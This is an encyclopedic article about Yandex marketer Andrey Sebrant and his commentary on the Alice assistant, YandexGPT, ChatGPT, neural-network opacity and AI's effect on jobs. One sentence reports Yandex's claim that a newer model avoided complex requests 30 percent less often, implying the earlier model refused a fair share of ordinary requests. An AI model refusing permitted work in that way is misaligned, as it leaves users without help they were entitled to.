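# Andrey Sebrant on ChatGPT, large language models and YandexGPT

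## Andrey Sebrant and the systems he comments on

Andrey Sebrant is a Russian marketing executive, university lecturer and podcaster who explains artificial intelligence to a general Russian-speaking audience. He began as a laser physicist, moved into Russia's internet business in its early years, and in 2004 joined Yandex, the technology company that runs Russia's best-known search engine. His public remarks cover voice assistants, machine learning, the future of work and, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, software that can hold a conversation and write on request. He has discussed this technology while working for Yandex, which makes and sells such software itself, including the voice assistant Alice and the YandexGPT family of language models.

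### From lasers to Yandex

*Sebrant, Andrei Yulianovich*, his entry in the Russian scientific publications database Math-Net.Ru, lists 14 papers that he co-wrote between 1980 and 1995. Most are about how a plasma (a hot, electrically charged gas) forms when a powerful laser pulse strikes metal or gas, how it spreads, and how much of the beam it absorbs. The earliest describes a carbon dioxide laser system that produced 100-gigawatt pulses lasting nanoseconds. ITMO.NEWS, the news site of ITMO University in St Petersburg, introduced him in a 2023 article on ChatGPT as "a researcher and the director of marketing services at Yandex", but none of the 14 papers listed is about computing. *Discovering Opportunities In AI And Machine Learning*, a profile by the marketing agency Webcertain, describes him as a doctor of physics.

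His second career seems to have started at GlasNet, one of the first internet companies in Russia, where he ran marketing. That is the first internet job listed in Webit's *Andrey Sebrant*, a biography for conference audiences. He also edited the Russian pages of About.com, an American portal, and oversaw production and planning at another portal, which the biography doesn't name but describes as the largest in Europe at the time. In 2002 he became editor-in-chief of the *Russian Journal of Internet Marketing*. Webit gives no years for the earlier jobs and places his physics in the late 1980s, but his last papers came out in 1995, so the two careers may have overlapped.

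Sebrant joined Yandex in 2004 as Director of Special Projects in the marketing department and became Director of Product Marketing in 2008. According to Webit, he supervised strategic planning, product development, market research and the company's communication with tens of millions of users in the second job. He still had that title when the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow, interviewed him, apparently in late 2015. By 28 March 2023 he was director of marketing services, but it is unclear when his title changed. Webcertain still listed him in a product marketing role, and on the board of the advertising industry body IAB Russia, after "nearly 25 years" in the trade, which suggests the late 2010s if he left physics around 1995. The March 2023 title is the latest with a firm date, and his position at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

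### How his job bears on his claims

Sebrant knows in some detail how Yandex's products work. In the RIAC interview he explained how the search engine learns which pages are good. If a user opens a result and never returns to the query, Yandex treats the visit as a vote for that site. If the user comes straight back and tries the next link, the first page probably did not answer the question. He said the company trusts this behaviour more than star ratings because people give stars on impulse. It combines such signals with hundreds of others. His explanation is clear and useful for a general audience, though it lacks the formulas an engineer would want, and his 2018 description of Alice is similar.

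Sebrant comments on models that other people build. At the ChatGPT meetup that ITMO held in March 2023, he was the moderator, while Alexander Krainov, Yandex's director for the development of AI technologies, was one of the invited experts. In September 2026, Yandex made Ekaterina Serazhim technical director of Alice AI, the current form of its assistant, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» назначил новых технических директоров «Алисы AI», «Поиска» и «Умных устройств»* (2026). Sebrant is close to the facts when he describes how a system behaves or what its users complain about, but he is passing on what colleagues know when he explains why a model fails or how soon engineers will fix it.

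He also has a commercial interest in promoting Yandex. The company has offered its advertising customers an interview with him about AI and machine learning, alongside interviews with its head of international mobile sales and the head of its web analytics service. He says "we" when he talks about Yandex and presents its results in a good light. He told RIAC that Yandex had entered Turkey, where people knew only Google, and had won about 7 percent of the desktop search market, which he called a clear test of competitiveness. The figure may well be right, but it also means that other companies held about 93 percent of the market. When asked whether Yandex would offer its services to Chinese users, he replied, "We don't really like to talk about our plans." He declined to comment on the ease of doing business in Russia.

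How much weight a remark deserves therefore depends on its subject. An admission that a Yandex product works badly is strong evidence, since Sebrant had good reason to keep it to himself, and he made several about Alice. A claim that Yandex can match foreign rivals needs support from figures produced outside the company. His predictions about jobs and society can be judged only by his arguments and by what happened afterwards, since neither his access nor his employer settles whether they are right.

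### The podcast and the lectures

When ITMO.NEWS asked Sebrant why he had started a podcast, he first answered, "Damned if I know." He then explained that people around him had begun making podcasts and kept inviting him on, and that he was often bored. The hosts asked when robots would enslave humanity, or how Yandex's driverless cars would solve the trolley problem, the puzzle of whether to steer a runaway tram away from several people and into one. He found these questions fun at first and annoying later. Once he saw that they would not improve, he decided that if he wanted to talk about something, he should do it himself.

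The story shows what Sebrant likes to talk about, but reveals very little about his view of AI risk. He called the questions obvious, but did not argue that they were confused or that machines could never be dangerous. The episodes his interviewer brought up were more down to earth. In one, he predicted which everyday things, including key rings, would disappear within twenty years. In another, he suggested that technology would rid companies of minor managers who only know how to monitor other people's work.

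Sebrant records his podcast with a portable recorder and a couple of microphones that he carries in a backpack, and thinks an expensive studio is overkill. He reads up on guests he does not know well, then improvises. His guests have included Dimitri Ozerkov, head of contemporary art at the Hermitage Museum and a professor at ITMO, and Alexandr Kapitonov, an ITMO academic who calls himself a "progressor". The word comes from the science fiction of Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, where it means someone from an advanced civilisation who tries to raise a less developed one to its level. The interviewer suggested that podcasting might be "progressorship" too, but Sebrant did not take up the compliment.

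He has also taught at the Higher School of Economics, a university in Moscow, according to ITMO.NEWS, which doesn't give dates or a subject. He criticizes conventional engineering education for assuming that people learn what is in the textbooks and then make similar things for the rest of their lives. He expects universities to change only when other forms of training start taking their students, because a financially sound university has no need to. He likes one reform, which lets students submit a working startup instead of a thesis, but concedes that it gives no way to grade them in particular subjects.

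This interest in education has a commercial side, which he described to RIAC. Online advertising had no textbooks and changed constantly, so Yandex taught its customers itself. A client who did not understand the product might buy the wrong thing, be disappointed and never come back. He was talking about the company's courses, and he presents the podcast as his own idea, but Yandex sells machine learning and it is useful to the company if the public understands it.

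### The systems

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes these numbers step by step to improve the predictions. To write a reply, the model predicts a small piece of text, adds it to the existing text, and predicts again. It can produce a letter, a summary or computer code this way. Developers usually then train the model further on examples of good answers, because a model that can continue any text will not necessarily do what a user asks.

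ChatGPT is a conversational service that the American company OpenAI built on its LLMs and released in November 2022. Users type requests and get answers in ordinary language. The service takes context (the earlier part of the conversation) into account, so a user can write "make it shorter" without repeating what "it" was. OpenAI has replaced the underlying model several times. In March 2023 it introduced GPT-4, which according to ITMO.NEWS could hold a long conversation while taking previous replies into account, write fiction and generate website code from a description.

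Yandex launched its voice assistant, Alice, in October 2017. In an interview from about early 2018, Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that Alice at that time had two separate modes. The chat mode drew on hundreds of thousands of dialogues between internet users and was poor at answering factual requests. In the search mode, Alice would stop chatting on command and return links or read out Wikipedia articles. Neither mode made much use of context, and Alice could not use a detail from ten exchanges earlier.

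YandexGPT is the family of LLMs that Yandex added to Alice on 17 May 2023. According to the Wikipedia article *Alice AI (AI model family)*, Yandex announced a ChatGPT counterpart in February 2023 and originally called the project YaLM 2.0, after an older series of its models. Yandex first trained the launch version on books, articles and websites that its search technology had selected as the most useful from billions of documents. It then refined the model on hundreds of thousands of well-written sample answers, which crowd workers and a team of "AI trainers" helped prepare. Users reached the new functions with the phrase "Alice, let's get creative!" and could then ask for a business letter, a travel route or ideas for a wedding present. The launch version did not use its previous replies as context. Yandex promised to fix this, and according to its company timeline, *History*, the model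 could use context and ask clarifying questions by the end of 2023.

YandexGPT 2 came out in September 2023, and Yandex (2023) advertised its ability to rewrite an answer for a different audience, such as explaining a difficult term to a child. In April 2024 the company put YandexGPT 3 into Neuro, a search product in which, as Yandex describes it, the search engine finds the sources and the model condenses them into one short answer with citations. Yandex has since replaced the YandexGPT name with Alice AI. The newest model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, is the subject of CNews' *«Яндекс» выпустил мощный суверенный ИИ, хорошо справляющийся с вопросами на русском языке* (2026). Yandex presented it as experimental in September 2026. It has 80 billion active parameters. The model is a "mixture of experts", a network of many parts, only some of which run for any given piece of text, and the 80 billion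 counts only the parameters in the parts that run.

### What survives of his commentary

Sebrant shares his views in interviews and lectures, at events he moderates, on his podcast and on his Telegram channel. The podcast and the channel are probably both called TechSparks, but none of his interviewers names either one, and the attribution is unconfirmed. Nearly everything that can be confidently quoted from him comes from four published texts.

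| Date | Occasion | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2015, judging by the events it mentions | Interview with RIAC | Yandex abroad, its training programmes, user data, search ranking, Russian competitiveness |
| Early 2018, on the same grounds | Interview with ITMO.NEWS after a lecture to students | Obstacles to machine learning, Alice, context, opaque models, automation, education |
| Undated, after Donald Trump's rise on Twitter | Interview with ITMO.NEWS about his podcast | Technology and society, efforts to halt it, universities, startups |
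| 28 March 2023 | ITMO.NEWS report on the ChatGPT meetup | ChatGPT's staying power, adapting at work |

In the sources, Sebrant discusses Alice and the opacity of neural networks at length and in his own words. His only comments on ChatGPT are two short remarks that a reporter chose from a whole evening. The podcast episodes would presumably fill many of the gaps, but the sources include their content only where an interviewer mentioned an episode.

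His dated statements also stop seven weeks before YandexGPT reached the public. They include no opinion on that model, its successors or the AI systems of 2024 to 2026. He may have said a lot about all of them since, on the podcast or Telegram. Any comparison of YandexGPT with ChatGPT has to rely on test results and statements by Yandex and its engineers.

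## What he said about conversation, context and opaque models

Sebrant gave his fullest account of how conversational software works in an interview with ITMO after a lecture to students. The interview is undated, but February 2018, about four months after Alice launched, fits best. The interviewer mentions recent talk at Davos about robots replacing workers and a recent winter school for finalists of the student competition "I am a professional". ITMO.NEWS had announced Sebrant as a speaker at the school, one of eleven planned for January and February, and a link on the website of SPbPU, another university in St Petersburg, puts the competition's final round in 2018. The announcement already calls him director of marketing services, so he probably held that title five years before the ChatGPT meetup.

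### Context

The interviewer asked when machines would understand context as well as words. Sebrant said it would take years and happen in steps. In his example, a user says "Alice, find my husband", talks about fishing for a while, and then asks something else about the husband. Alice would register the change of topic but answer the new question as if nothing had come before it. He called this "an entirely computational issue" and said Yandex did not have the physical resources to solve it.

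Yandex publicly described Alice more favorably than Sebrant did, crediting it with "advanced understanding of context" from its launch in *An update on our intelligent assistant Alice* (May 2018). Both accounts can be true if the company meant that Alice could handle a quick follow-up to the previous question. Sebrant's admission is the better evidence on longer conversations.

An LLM deals with the husband and the fishing by rereading the conversation. The model keeps nothing between replies, so each time the user writes, the program around it supplies the whole conversation again with the new message at the end. If the user now asks "When will he be back?", the words "find my husband" are still in the text.

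To connect "he" with "husband", most LLMs use a procedure called attention. The program splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query for "he" by the key of each earlier token, number by number, and adds up the products. A high total means the earlier token is relevant to "he". The model converts the totals into weights that sum to 1 and uses them to blend the values. If "husband" gets a weight of 0.7 and the words about fishing get almost none, most of the blended information comes from "husband", even if that word appeared much earlier in the text.

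In standard attention, the model scores every token against every other, so *n* tokens need about *n*² scores. Ten exchanges of 50 tokens each make 500 tokens and 250,000 scores. A hundred exchanges make 5,000 tokens and 25 million scores, so ten times the text takes a hundred times the work. A model that scores tokens only against earlier ones can skip nearly half of them, but the growth is the same. The model also repeats the procedure in each of its layers. ITMO's *Crucial skills for AI engineers today* lists prefix caching, which saves some of this work by storing results for text the system has already processed. New tokens still need scores against all the old ones, though, and the stored results take up more memory as the conversation grows.

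Sebrant's diagnosis was about half right, in that computing power did matter. By May 2018 Alice was handling tens of millions of interactions a day, and each needed a quick answer. Yandex notes in its company history that the transformers (networks built around attention) it adopted for search in 2020 needed "huge amounts of computing resources". A year later three of its supercomputers topped the Russian rankings.

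But 250,000 scores were not many for a computer even in 2018. The methods of the time were a bigger limitation. Google researchers had published the transformer only in June 2017. Much dialogue software still read words one by one and compressed everything into a single list of fixed length, so early details faded, and faster chips alone would not have fixed that. When YandexGPT reached Alice in May 2023, Yandex had both the supercomputers and the language model, yet the model learned to use context only by the end of the year. Hardware rarely improves greatly in seven months, so better training and software probably account for most of the improvement, although the cost of processing longer texts for millions of people may have played a part. Sebrant came close to this view a moment later in the interview, when he was asked why Alice could not adapt to each user and said Yandex needed more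 computing capacity "and better algorithms".

Limited memory was still a research problem in 2026. Skoltech's *Russian researchers have found a way to optimize AI models* (2026) describes work with Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and the AIRI Institute. An assistant can save memory by compressing a long dialogue, and the researchers found a way to detect when the compression starts to destroy meaning. They used it to update Sberbank's assistant, GigaChat. Their method gets more out of limited hardware, so the shortage Sebrant described and the missing algorithms were never entirely separate problems.

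### Alice's personality

Sebrant called Alice's chat mode the "chatterbox" and admitted that the search mode was boring to talk to. He expected Yandex to combine the two so smoothly that users would not notice the difference.

When the interviewer asked whether voice assistants made technology seem more human, Sebrant said yes and called Alice "Runet's collective unconscious", a phrase he admitted might sound pretentious. Runet is the Russian-language internet, and "collective unconscious" is the psychologist Carl Jung's term for a layer of the mind that all people share. He meant that Alice had learned its way of talking from internet users' dialogues, so people who complained that it was insolent were complaining about how Russians talk online.

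That is a good line, but it understates Yandex's role. Some of Alice's cheek came from Runet, but Yandex also wanted a sharp-tongued assistant. The company had designed Alice to be a young, ironic woman, with help from the journalist Vladimir Guriev. It trained the network first on Russian classics, including Tolstoy and Dostoevsky, and only then on live text from the internet. When early tests produced impertinent replies, Yandex added filters and lists of forbidden words to prevent abuse and limit what Alice said about violence, hatred and politics.

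Later training gave the company much finer control. Suppose a network's training text includes 100 online replies to the question "What should I cook tonight?" Fifty-five are jokes or insults, 30 tell the person to look it up, and 15 suggest a dish. A network that has learned only to predict the next words will suggest a dish about 15 times in 100. Its developers can then train it further on chosen answers, nearly all of which name a dish and explain how to make it. Each example adjusts the parameters a little, making such answers more probable and jokes less so. The network learns about cooking mostly in the first stage, from recipes in its training text. The second stage changes which parts of that text it draws on when somebody asks for help.

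Yandex refined YandexGPT in this way before the May 2023 launch. The 2018 Alice was trained on ordinary dialogues between people, while crowd workers and Yandex's trainers prepared the later examples. So the "collective unconscious" describes the 2018 Alice better than its successor, whose answers reflect what those workers and trainers considered good. Such training can have side effects, including too much caution. www1.ru's *Advanced version of "Chat with Alice"* (2025) reports Yandex's claim that an updated model avoided complex requests 30 percent less often, which implies that the previous one had avoided a fair number.

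### The forecasts

Sebrant said Yandex already knew how to make a good Alice "to everyone's liking" in a year or two, but he saw no way to make a separate Alice for each user in two years. Both periods ended in early 2020 at the latest. He gave no date for merging the two modes.

The first forecast is hard to judge because Sebrant did not say what "good" meant. By May 2018 Alice could plan a route, find a petrol station or a parking space, convert currencies, set a timer and play more than 16 games. He was right that it would be popular. Yandex had sold over a million smart speakers with Alice by spring 2021, and 66 million people a month were using the assistant by April 2024. But the company's own figures suggest that good conversation came several years later than he expected. When Yandex put YandexGPT 3 into Alice in April 2024, it said the assistant could now address 95 percent of queries,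 up from 60 percent. Yandex did not explain what counted as addressing a query, and a company announcing an upgrade has a reason to make the old version look bad. Even so, an assistant that could address only 60 percent of queries was not the Alice for everyone that Sebrant had expected by 2020.

The modes took about six years to merge. At first YandexGPT was another separate mode, which users needed a special phrase to reach. The April 2024 version dropped the phrase. Alice could then handle a short-range version of the husband problem, connecting a question such as "How much time will it take?" with the request for a breakfast recipe just before it.

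Sebrant was more cautious about a personalised Alice, and he was right. Users had complained to Yandex that Alice spoke to everyone in the same way and never learned what interested them. He replied that building 50 million custom Alices was too complex and too expensive. No personalised Alice had appeared by 2020. In July 2025 Yandex was offering paying "Pro" subscribers a version that took into account hobbies and preferences from past dialogues. That October, Yandex's *Alice, what's new?* (2025) promised "My Memory", a section of the chat for notes, lists and reminders. It went first to buyers of the company's Drops earbuds, which according to Yandex (2026) went on sale in June 2026.

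Sebrant did not foresee that nobody would need to build 50 million Alices. The usual method is to keep one model for everyone, store notes about each user, and add the relevant notes to the model's input. Yandex's *Chat personalization*, a help page for the chat service on its Turkish site, describes a system that saves what users reveal about themselves and adapts its suggestions to them. The system is on by default, and switching it off does not delete the saved data. ChatGPT developed similarly. It first saved notes when users asked it to, and in April 2025 OpenAI added a wider use of past chats. Once a model could use a long context, a personal assistant became much cheaper. Sebrant had treated context and personalisation as separate problems, with personalisation the "more global" one.

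He made no forecast about agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps, but his point about computing power applies to them. In 2018 Alice could already check an address and open a filled-in taxi order, leaving the user to press the button. The delivery agent that Yandex promised in October 2025 was to choose a rate and fill in the order form, so the result would look much the same to the customer. The difference is who decides the steps. Pavel Kaplya, who heads product development for Alice, told the Russian technology magazine Computerra in September 2026 that his team uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model itself decides which tools to use, in what order, and when the job is finished. www1.ru's *Alice Became an Analyst* (2026) describes one such system, a research mode that searches the internet, compares documents and can write and run code to check its calculations.

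Kaplya said an ordinary assistant must answer within a few seconds, but an agent may run for minutes on expensive graphics processors. If it crashes halfway, Yandex loses the computation, and the agent may already have done something in an outside service, such as making a booking. The company therefore built AgTS, a system that records each request and response, again outside the model, so that the agent can resume where it stopped. Yandex had no plans yet to put full agents into its smart speakers, so by late 2026 what Alice could do again depended on where people used it.

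### Opacity and error

The interviewer suggested to Sebrant that people distrusted neural networks, especially in medicine, because they were black boxes. Sebrant expected the networks to become even more complex, and they did. In 2022 Yandex published a model with 100 billion parameters. But he thought the distrust was psychological. To show why neural networks were hard to explain, he gave a simpler example from Yandex's search engine, which represented every query as a 300-dimensional semantic vector.

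A semantic vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. In *Yandex launches new algorithm named Palekh to improve search results*, Schwartz quotes the company's explanation of the method, which it introduced in 2016. A neural network gives each query and each document 300 numbers, and a document is relevant if its numbers are close to the query's. The method can match texts that have no words in common.

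Two numbers are enough to show how this works. Let the first say how far a text is about films and the second how far it is about sport. Someone searches for "man alone on an island with a volleyball", and the network gives the query the vector (0.8, 0.3). A review of the film *Cast Away* has (0.9, 0.2), and a page of volleyball rules has (0.1, 0.9). The distance between two points is the square root of the sum of the squared differences:

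- Query to review: √(0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.14
- Query to rules: √(0.7² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.92

The review is far closer, even if it never mentions a volleyball and the other page mentions one in every line. With 300 numbers, the formula is the same, but there are 300 squared differences to add up.

Each number in the example has a plain meaning, but Sebrant said that none of the 300 real axes measures anything with a name in human language. There is a good mathematical reason to believe him. Rotating the whole space changes every coordinate but leaves the distances the same, so if a network needs only the distances, nothing makes its axes line up with human ideas.

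His next argument is weaker. He said a human brain cannot conceptualise an object in 300 dimensions, which is true if conceptualising means picturing. But people can reason about things they cannot picture, as Sebrant had done for years as a physicist. He also allowed that Yandex could explain why a particular query had produced a particular result, with perhaps a year of work, so such explanations were laborious but possible. The semantic vector was also only part of the calculation. Palekh's neural networks supplied one of about 1,500 ranking factors, and Yandex's *New Intelligent Search Algorithm “Korolyov”* (2017) says that the results of Palekh's successor likewise fed into a separate ranking system.

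Sebrant then compared neural networks with phones. At the lecture he had asked the audience whether they understood the wave function of an electron, on which their smartphones depend. Very few did, and the others were happy not to know as long as the phone worked. In this sense, he said, a phone is a black box too.

The comparison holds for users but not for engineers. A phone's owner does not need to understand it because engineers do. They can predict roughly how a battery will age and at what temperature the phone will shut down, and when phones of one type start to fail, they can usually trace the fault to a part. Nobody could do this for a large neural network in 2018. It is also usually obvious when a phone is broken, whereas a wrong answer from an LLM can read just like a right one.

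Medicines would have been a better example for Sebrant to use. Doctors have prescribed some drugs for decades without fully understanding how they work, because trials showed how often they helped and harmed patients. People can come to trust a neural network in the same way if someone has measured its errors. But Sebrant had explained earlier in the interview why this was hard in medicine. Hospitals still kept most cardiograms on paper, and machine learning required the cardiogram, the treatment and the long-term outcome together, which could take years to collect. Without those records, nobody can train the system or check how often it is wrong.

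Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have since made the models less opaque. Single axes of the space rarely mean anything, but researchers have found many directions through it that match recognisable concepts. In 2024 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found a pattern inside one of them that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When its researchers strengthened the pattern, Claude began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace some of the steps by which a model reaches a particular answer. By late 2026 they still had no complete account of any large model, and could not reliably predict which questions it would get wrong. Since 2025 Alice has had a mode that displays its reasoning step by step, but the model generates that text as it generates any other, and it may not match the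 computation that produced the answer. The source citations that Yandex added in 2024 are more modest but probably more useful, because a reader can check a claim without knowing anything about the network.

Sebrant also had an explanation for why people judge machines so harshly. A few weeks before the interview, he had talked with Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences for his work on judgment. Sebrant said Kahneman believed that those who protest most against machines making important decisions are really turning them into gods. They expect perfect accuracy and instant answers to problems that people have failed to solve for decades, so every mistake scandalises them. Sebrant partly blamed journalists, who he thought treat each machine error as a world-shaking event. This is Sebrant's summary of a private conversation, and Kahneman may have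 put it more carefully.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who rejects a system merely because it makes mistakes, since the alternative is usually a person who makes them too. It doesn't address critics who ask for the error rate or worry that one faulty model will repeat the same mistake for millions of people. Sebrant's example of resistance was a boss who lets a new system choose only from decisions he has personally approved. Sebrant called such a system a waste of money, and sometimes it would be. But if nobody can predict when the system will fail, restricting it to approved decisions is also an easy way to limit the damage. Critics raise expectations, but so did Yandex when it launched YandexGPT in Alice. The announcement called the assistant nearly as effective as a human expert, while warning that it might "occasionally make factual errors".

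## ChatGPT, jobs and attempts to slow technology

ITMO held a ChatGPT meetup on 28 March 2023, four months after the service launched and two weeks after GPT-4 came out. Several dozen students and developers attended, and some showed what they had made, including an educational cartoon about AI and a virtual world for a club. Sebrant, who moderated, said ChatGPT had kept up its initial hype months after its release, according to ITMO.NEWS. The outlet does not report why he thought the interest had lasted or how long he expected it to continue.

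Alexander Krainov predicted that evening that within a year nobody would "lift an eyebrow" at what ChatGPT could do, yet it would change people's lives as much as the internet had. He also thought generative networks could give each young child something like a private teacher for every subject. A headline in an ITMO.NEWS list, apparently for this article, attributes the one-year forecast to the "Yandex Director for AI". Readers could mistake this for Sebrant, who was also a Yandex director, but the forecast was Krainov's.

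### Replacement by teammates

Sebrant also said that evening that people must adapt quickly to changing circumstances to stay in demand at work. According to him, every high-tech company he visited still employed people, and those who lost their jobs were replaced "not by robots, but by their own teammates", who had been a little quicker to grasp new technology.

The argument starts from the fact that high-tech firms still need people. That was true in 2023, but we can't infer from it how many they will need. These firms are also more likely than most to be growing, so someone who mainly visits them will see relatively few lay-offs.

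Sebrant also said that displaced workers "sometimes" lose out to colleagues who have adapted better, which is plausible for office work. The ITMO.NEWS article cites a survey by the professional network Fishbowl in which nearly 30 percent of participants already used ChatGPT at work, so anyone who ignored it was competing with people who used it. The Higher School of Economics has since found the same pressure in Russia. Its bulletin *ИИ трансформирует спрос на компетенции работников* (2026) describes work that increasingly involves AI and sorts workers into five categories by how much they use it.

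An early lead may not last, though, once everyone else has the same tool. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2023), studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 14 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained 34 percent, while the most experienced gained almost nothing. The tool had passed on some of what the best agents knew, so their advantage shrank.

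Sebrant concludes that adaptability protects a worker. That is good advice for one person, but it does not apply to the whole workforce. Suppose three people in an office write reports, and AI lets one person do the work of three. If the office needs no more reports than before, it can cut two of the jobs. The person who learned the tool first will probably stay, and the others can truthfully say that a teammate replaced them. But if all three had learned it equally fast, the software would still have removed the need for two of them.

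How many jobs survive depends on demand. If each worker produces *a* times as much and customers want *d* times as much, the number of jobs changes by a factor of *d/a*. In the office, *a* is 3, so two of the three jobs survive if cheaper reports double the demand, and all three survive if demand triples. For the customer-support agents, *a* was 1.14 on average, so a firm with 100 agents and an unchanged number of calls could manage with 88. Adaptability doesn't affect *d*, but it helps determine who keeps the remaining jobs.

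Workers who adapt may also keep their jobs but earn less. Fortune reported this objection from the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey in February 2023, seven weeks before the meetup. Frey compared ChatGPT with Uber's arrival in the taxi trade. Satellite navigation and an app let many more people drive passengers, and the extra competition reduced existing drivers' earnings. A tool that makes writing easier could do the same to people who write for a living.

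Sebrant had given more specific advice about adaptation years before the meetup. At a lecture that ITMO.NEWS reported, probably in 2017, he told students to expect to retrain throughout their lives, to work in teams of "creative people and creative machines", and to learn how to teach algorithms as well as people. In the 2018 interview he recommended a second specialty unrelated to the first, an idea he took from a Microsoft book. He said colleagues prefer a good programmer who also plays the guitar, and he thought a brilliant coder whom nobody could bear to talk to would end up off the team.

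The advice about teaching algorithms has held up well. Anastasia Cherkesova reports in *Яндекс привлечёт до 1000 специалистов по обучению ИИ* that Yandex planned to take on up to 1,000 AI trainers by the end of 2026. But they would teach its neural networks finance, medicine and engineering, so the work suits people who already have a profession. The ITMO.NEWS article on the meetup offered another new occupation, prompt engineering, which means knowing what to ask a model to get the desired result, but *The Wall Street Journal* was calling the job obsolete by April 2025.

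### Call centres

Five years before the meetup, Sebrant had said that robots did replace people. His ITMO interviewer cited a McKinsey forecast that up to 800 million people might lose their jobs by 2030 and asked how to persuade them that this was natural. Sebrant replied that many organisations, including Yandex, had long ago begun to replace call-centre operators with robots. His example was Elena, a robot consultant that the mobile company Megafon had built on Yandex technology. He admitted that many callers still asked Elena to put them through to a human.

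His 2017 lecture suggests how the two remarks fit together. He said that people and algorithms cooperate on tasks that need creativity, while algorithms take over the rest. On that view, a machine replaces the call-centre operator, but a programmer is more threatened by a programmer with better tools. ChatGPT complicates this distinction because it writes both text and code, so it can do creative as well as routine work. As early as 2018, according to investinregions.ru, the futurist Martin Ford warned the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that automation was "climbing the skills ladder" and would reach far beyond factories and warehouses.

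Sebrant was not sorry to see the operators' work disappear. He called it boring and said he had never met anyone who had dreamed of it as a child. He suggested that operators might become drone operators instead, a more exciting job that needed no special skills and took only a couple of months to learn. But few people dreamed as children of the jobs they now do, and the short training also has a drawback. If anyone can learn a job in two months, many people will apply for it and employers need not pay much. By his own rule, a job that needs no special skill is also a likely candidate for automation. He never said how many drone operators the economy would need. Since 2022 much of the demand for them in Russia has come from the army fighting in Ukraine, though he was not recommending a military career.

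The Swedish payments company Klarna later tried replacing customer-service agents on a large scale. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, which it said was the work of 700 full-time agents. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach one. Sebrant was right that software could take over much of the work, but the callers who asked Elena for a human also had good reason to.

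In 2024, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that the number of American customer service representatives, including those who work outside call centres, would fall by 5 percent between 2023 and 2033. A decline that slow could happen largely through employers not replacing people who leave, with few operators having to retrain.

Yandex has continued to look for ways to automate such work. In an undated advertisement in its *Vacancies*, it seeks someone in Moscow to lead a contact centre and use "AI-based solutions" to change how the company communicates with drivers abroad. Applicants need fluent English and experience running complex programmes across departments. Automating call centres does create jobs like this one, but an operator could not train for it in two months.

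It is still uncertain how much of this applies to Russia as a whole. In *Риски внедрения искусственного интеллекта для занятости в России* (2026), the economist Rostislav Kapeliushnikov scored narrowly defined occupations for their risk from AI. He described the study as the first in the Russian literature to assess AI's potential effect on the country's labour market. Sebrant had no such estimate when he spoke in 2018 and 2023. Risk scores measure how AI might affect an occupation, not how many people will lose their jobs.

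### The farming analogy

Sebrant gave his broadest defence of technological change in the undated interview about his podcast. The interview seems to predate ChatGPT, and he was talking about technology in general. The interviewer had mentioned a "new Luddism", after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and the complaint that each new delivery app puts ten nearby food stalls out of business.

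Sebrant told ITMO.NEWS that people had been saying this for hundreds of years. Farming once occupied 80 percent of the population and was part of their ethics as well as their living. Mechanized farming then replaced small peasant plots. Farmers are now under 10 percent of the population in developed countries, and they produce enough to export. "And there was no moral catastrophe," he said. Some people took to drink when machines replaced their horses, but he was sure that those who moved to the cities lived richer and more interesting lives than their ancestors. He said small shopkeepers would also be displaced, though not instantly, and their children might one day think of shopkeeping as people now think of ploughing from childhood to death.

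He was right about the long run. Hardly anyone in a rich country would go back to a peasant's life, and new work did appear. David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940.

But farming shrank slowly. Its share of American workers fell from about 41 percent in 1900 to about 4 percent in 1970, or roughly half a percentage point a year. Most farmers could finish their working lives on the land while their children took jobs in town, which is how Sebrant imagined the end of small shops. His 2017 lecture undermines the comparison, because he said many occupations would soon last less than a human lifetime. If so, the same person would have to change occupations several times. He also knew that people are bad at predicting how quickly machines will improve.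 In the same lecture, he recalled that journalists in 2014 had expected computers to need at least ten years to win at the board game Go, and AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol two years later.

The transition can also be long and hard for the people who live through it. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), found that output per worker in Britain rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Somebody who started work in 1790 could have died before the Industrial Revolution raised wages much. The American telephone exchange is an even closer parallel to Sebrant's call centres. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), studied what happened when mechanical switching replaced operators, most of them young women, between 1920 and 1940. Later generations of young women found work at the same rate as before, including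 in offices and restaurants. But the operators who were replaced were more likely to be in worse-paid jobs or out of work ten years later, so Sebrant's optimism fits their experience less well than that of later generations.

"No moral catastrophe" is an odd phrase from someone educated in the Soviet Union. In 1926 about 82 percent of the Soviet population was rural, close to Sebrant's 80 percent. The state then forced peasants off their own plots and into collective farms, promising them tractors, and the famine of 1932–33 killed at least five million people. This history shows that the outcome depended on what governments did during the change as well as on the technology. It does not refute a claim about machines, because political coercion caused the disaster and many countries mechanised without one.

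Economic history cannot settle whether new work must always appear. The economist Wassily Leontief pointed out in 1983 that tractors had first reduced the role of horses in farming and then ended it. The railway had created plenty of short-distance haulage for horses, but no new work appeared for them after the tractor. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, own property and vote, but AI threatens the first of these advantages if it can learn the new trades too. Sebrant said in 2017 that new occupations are safer because machines have to learn from someone. That gives people a head start, and its length depends on how quickly the machines learn.

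### Stopping technology

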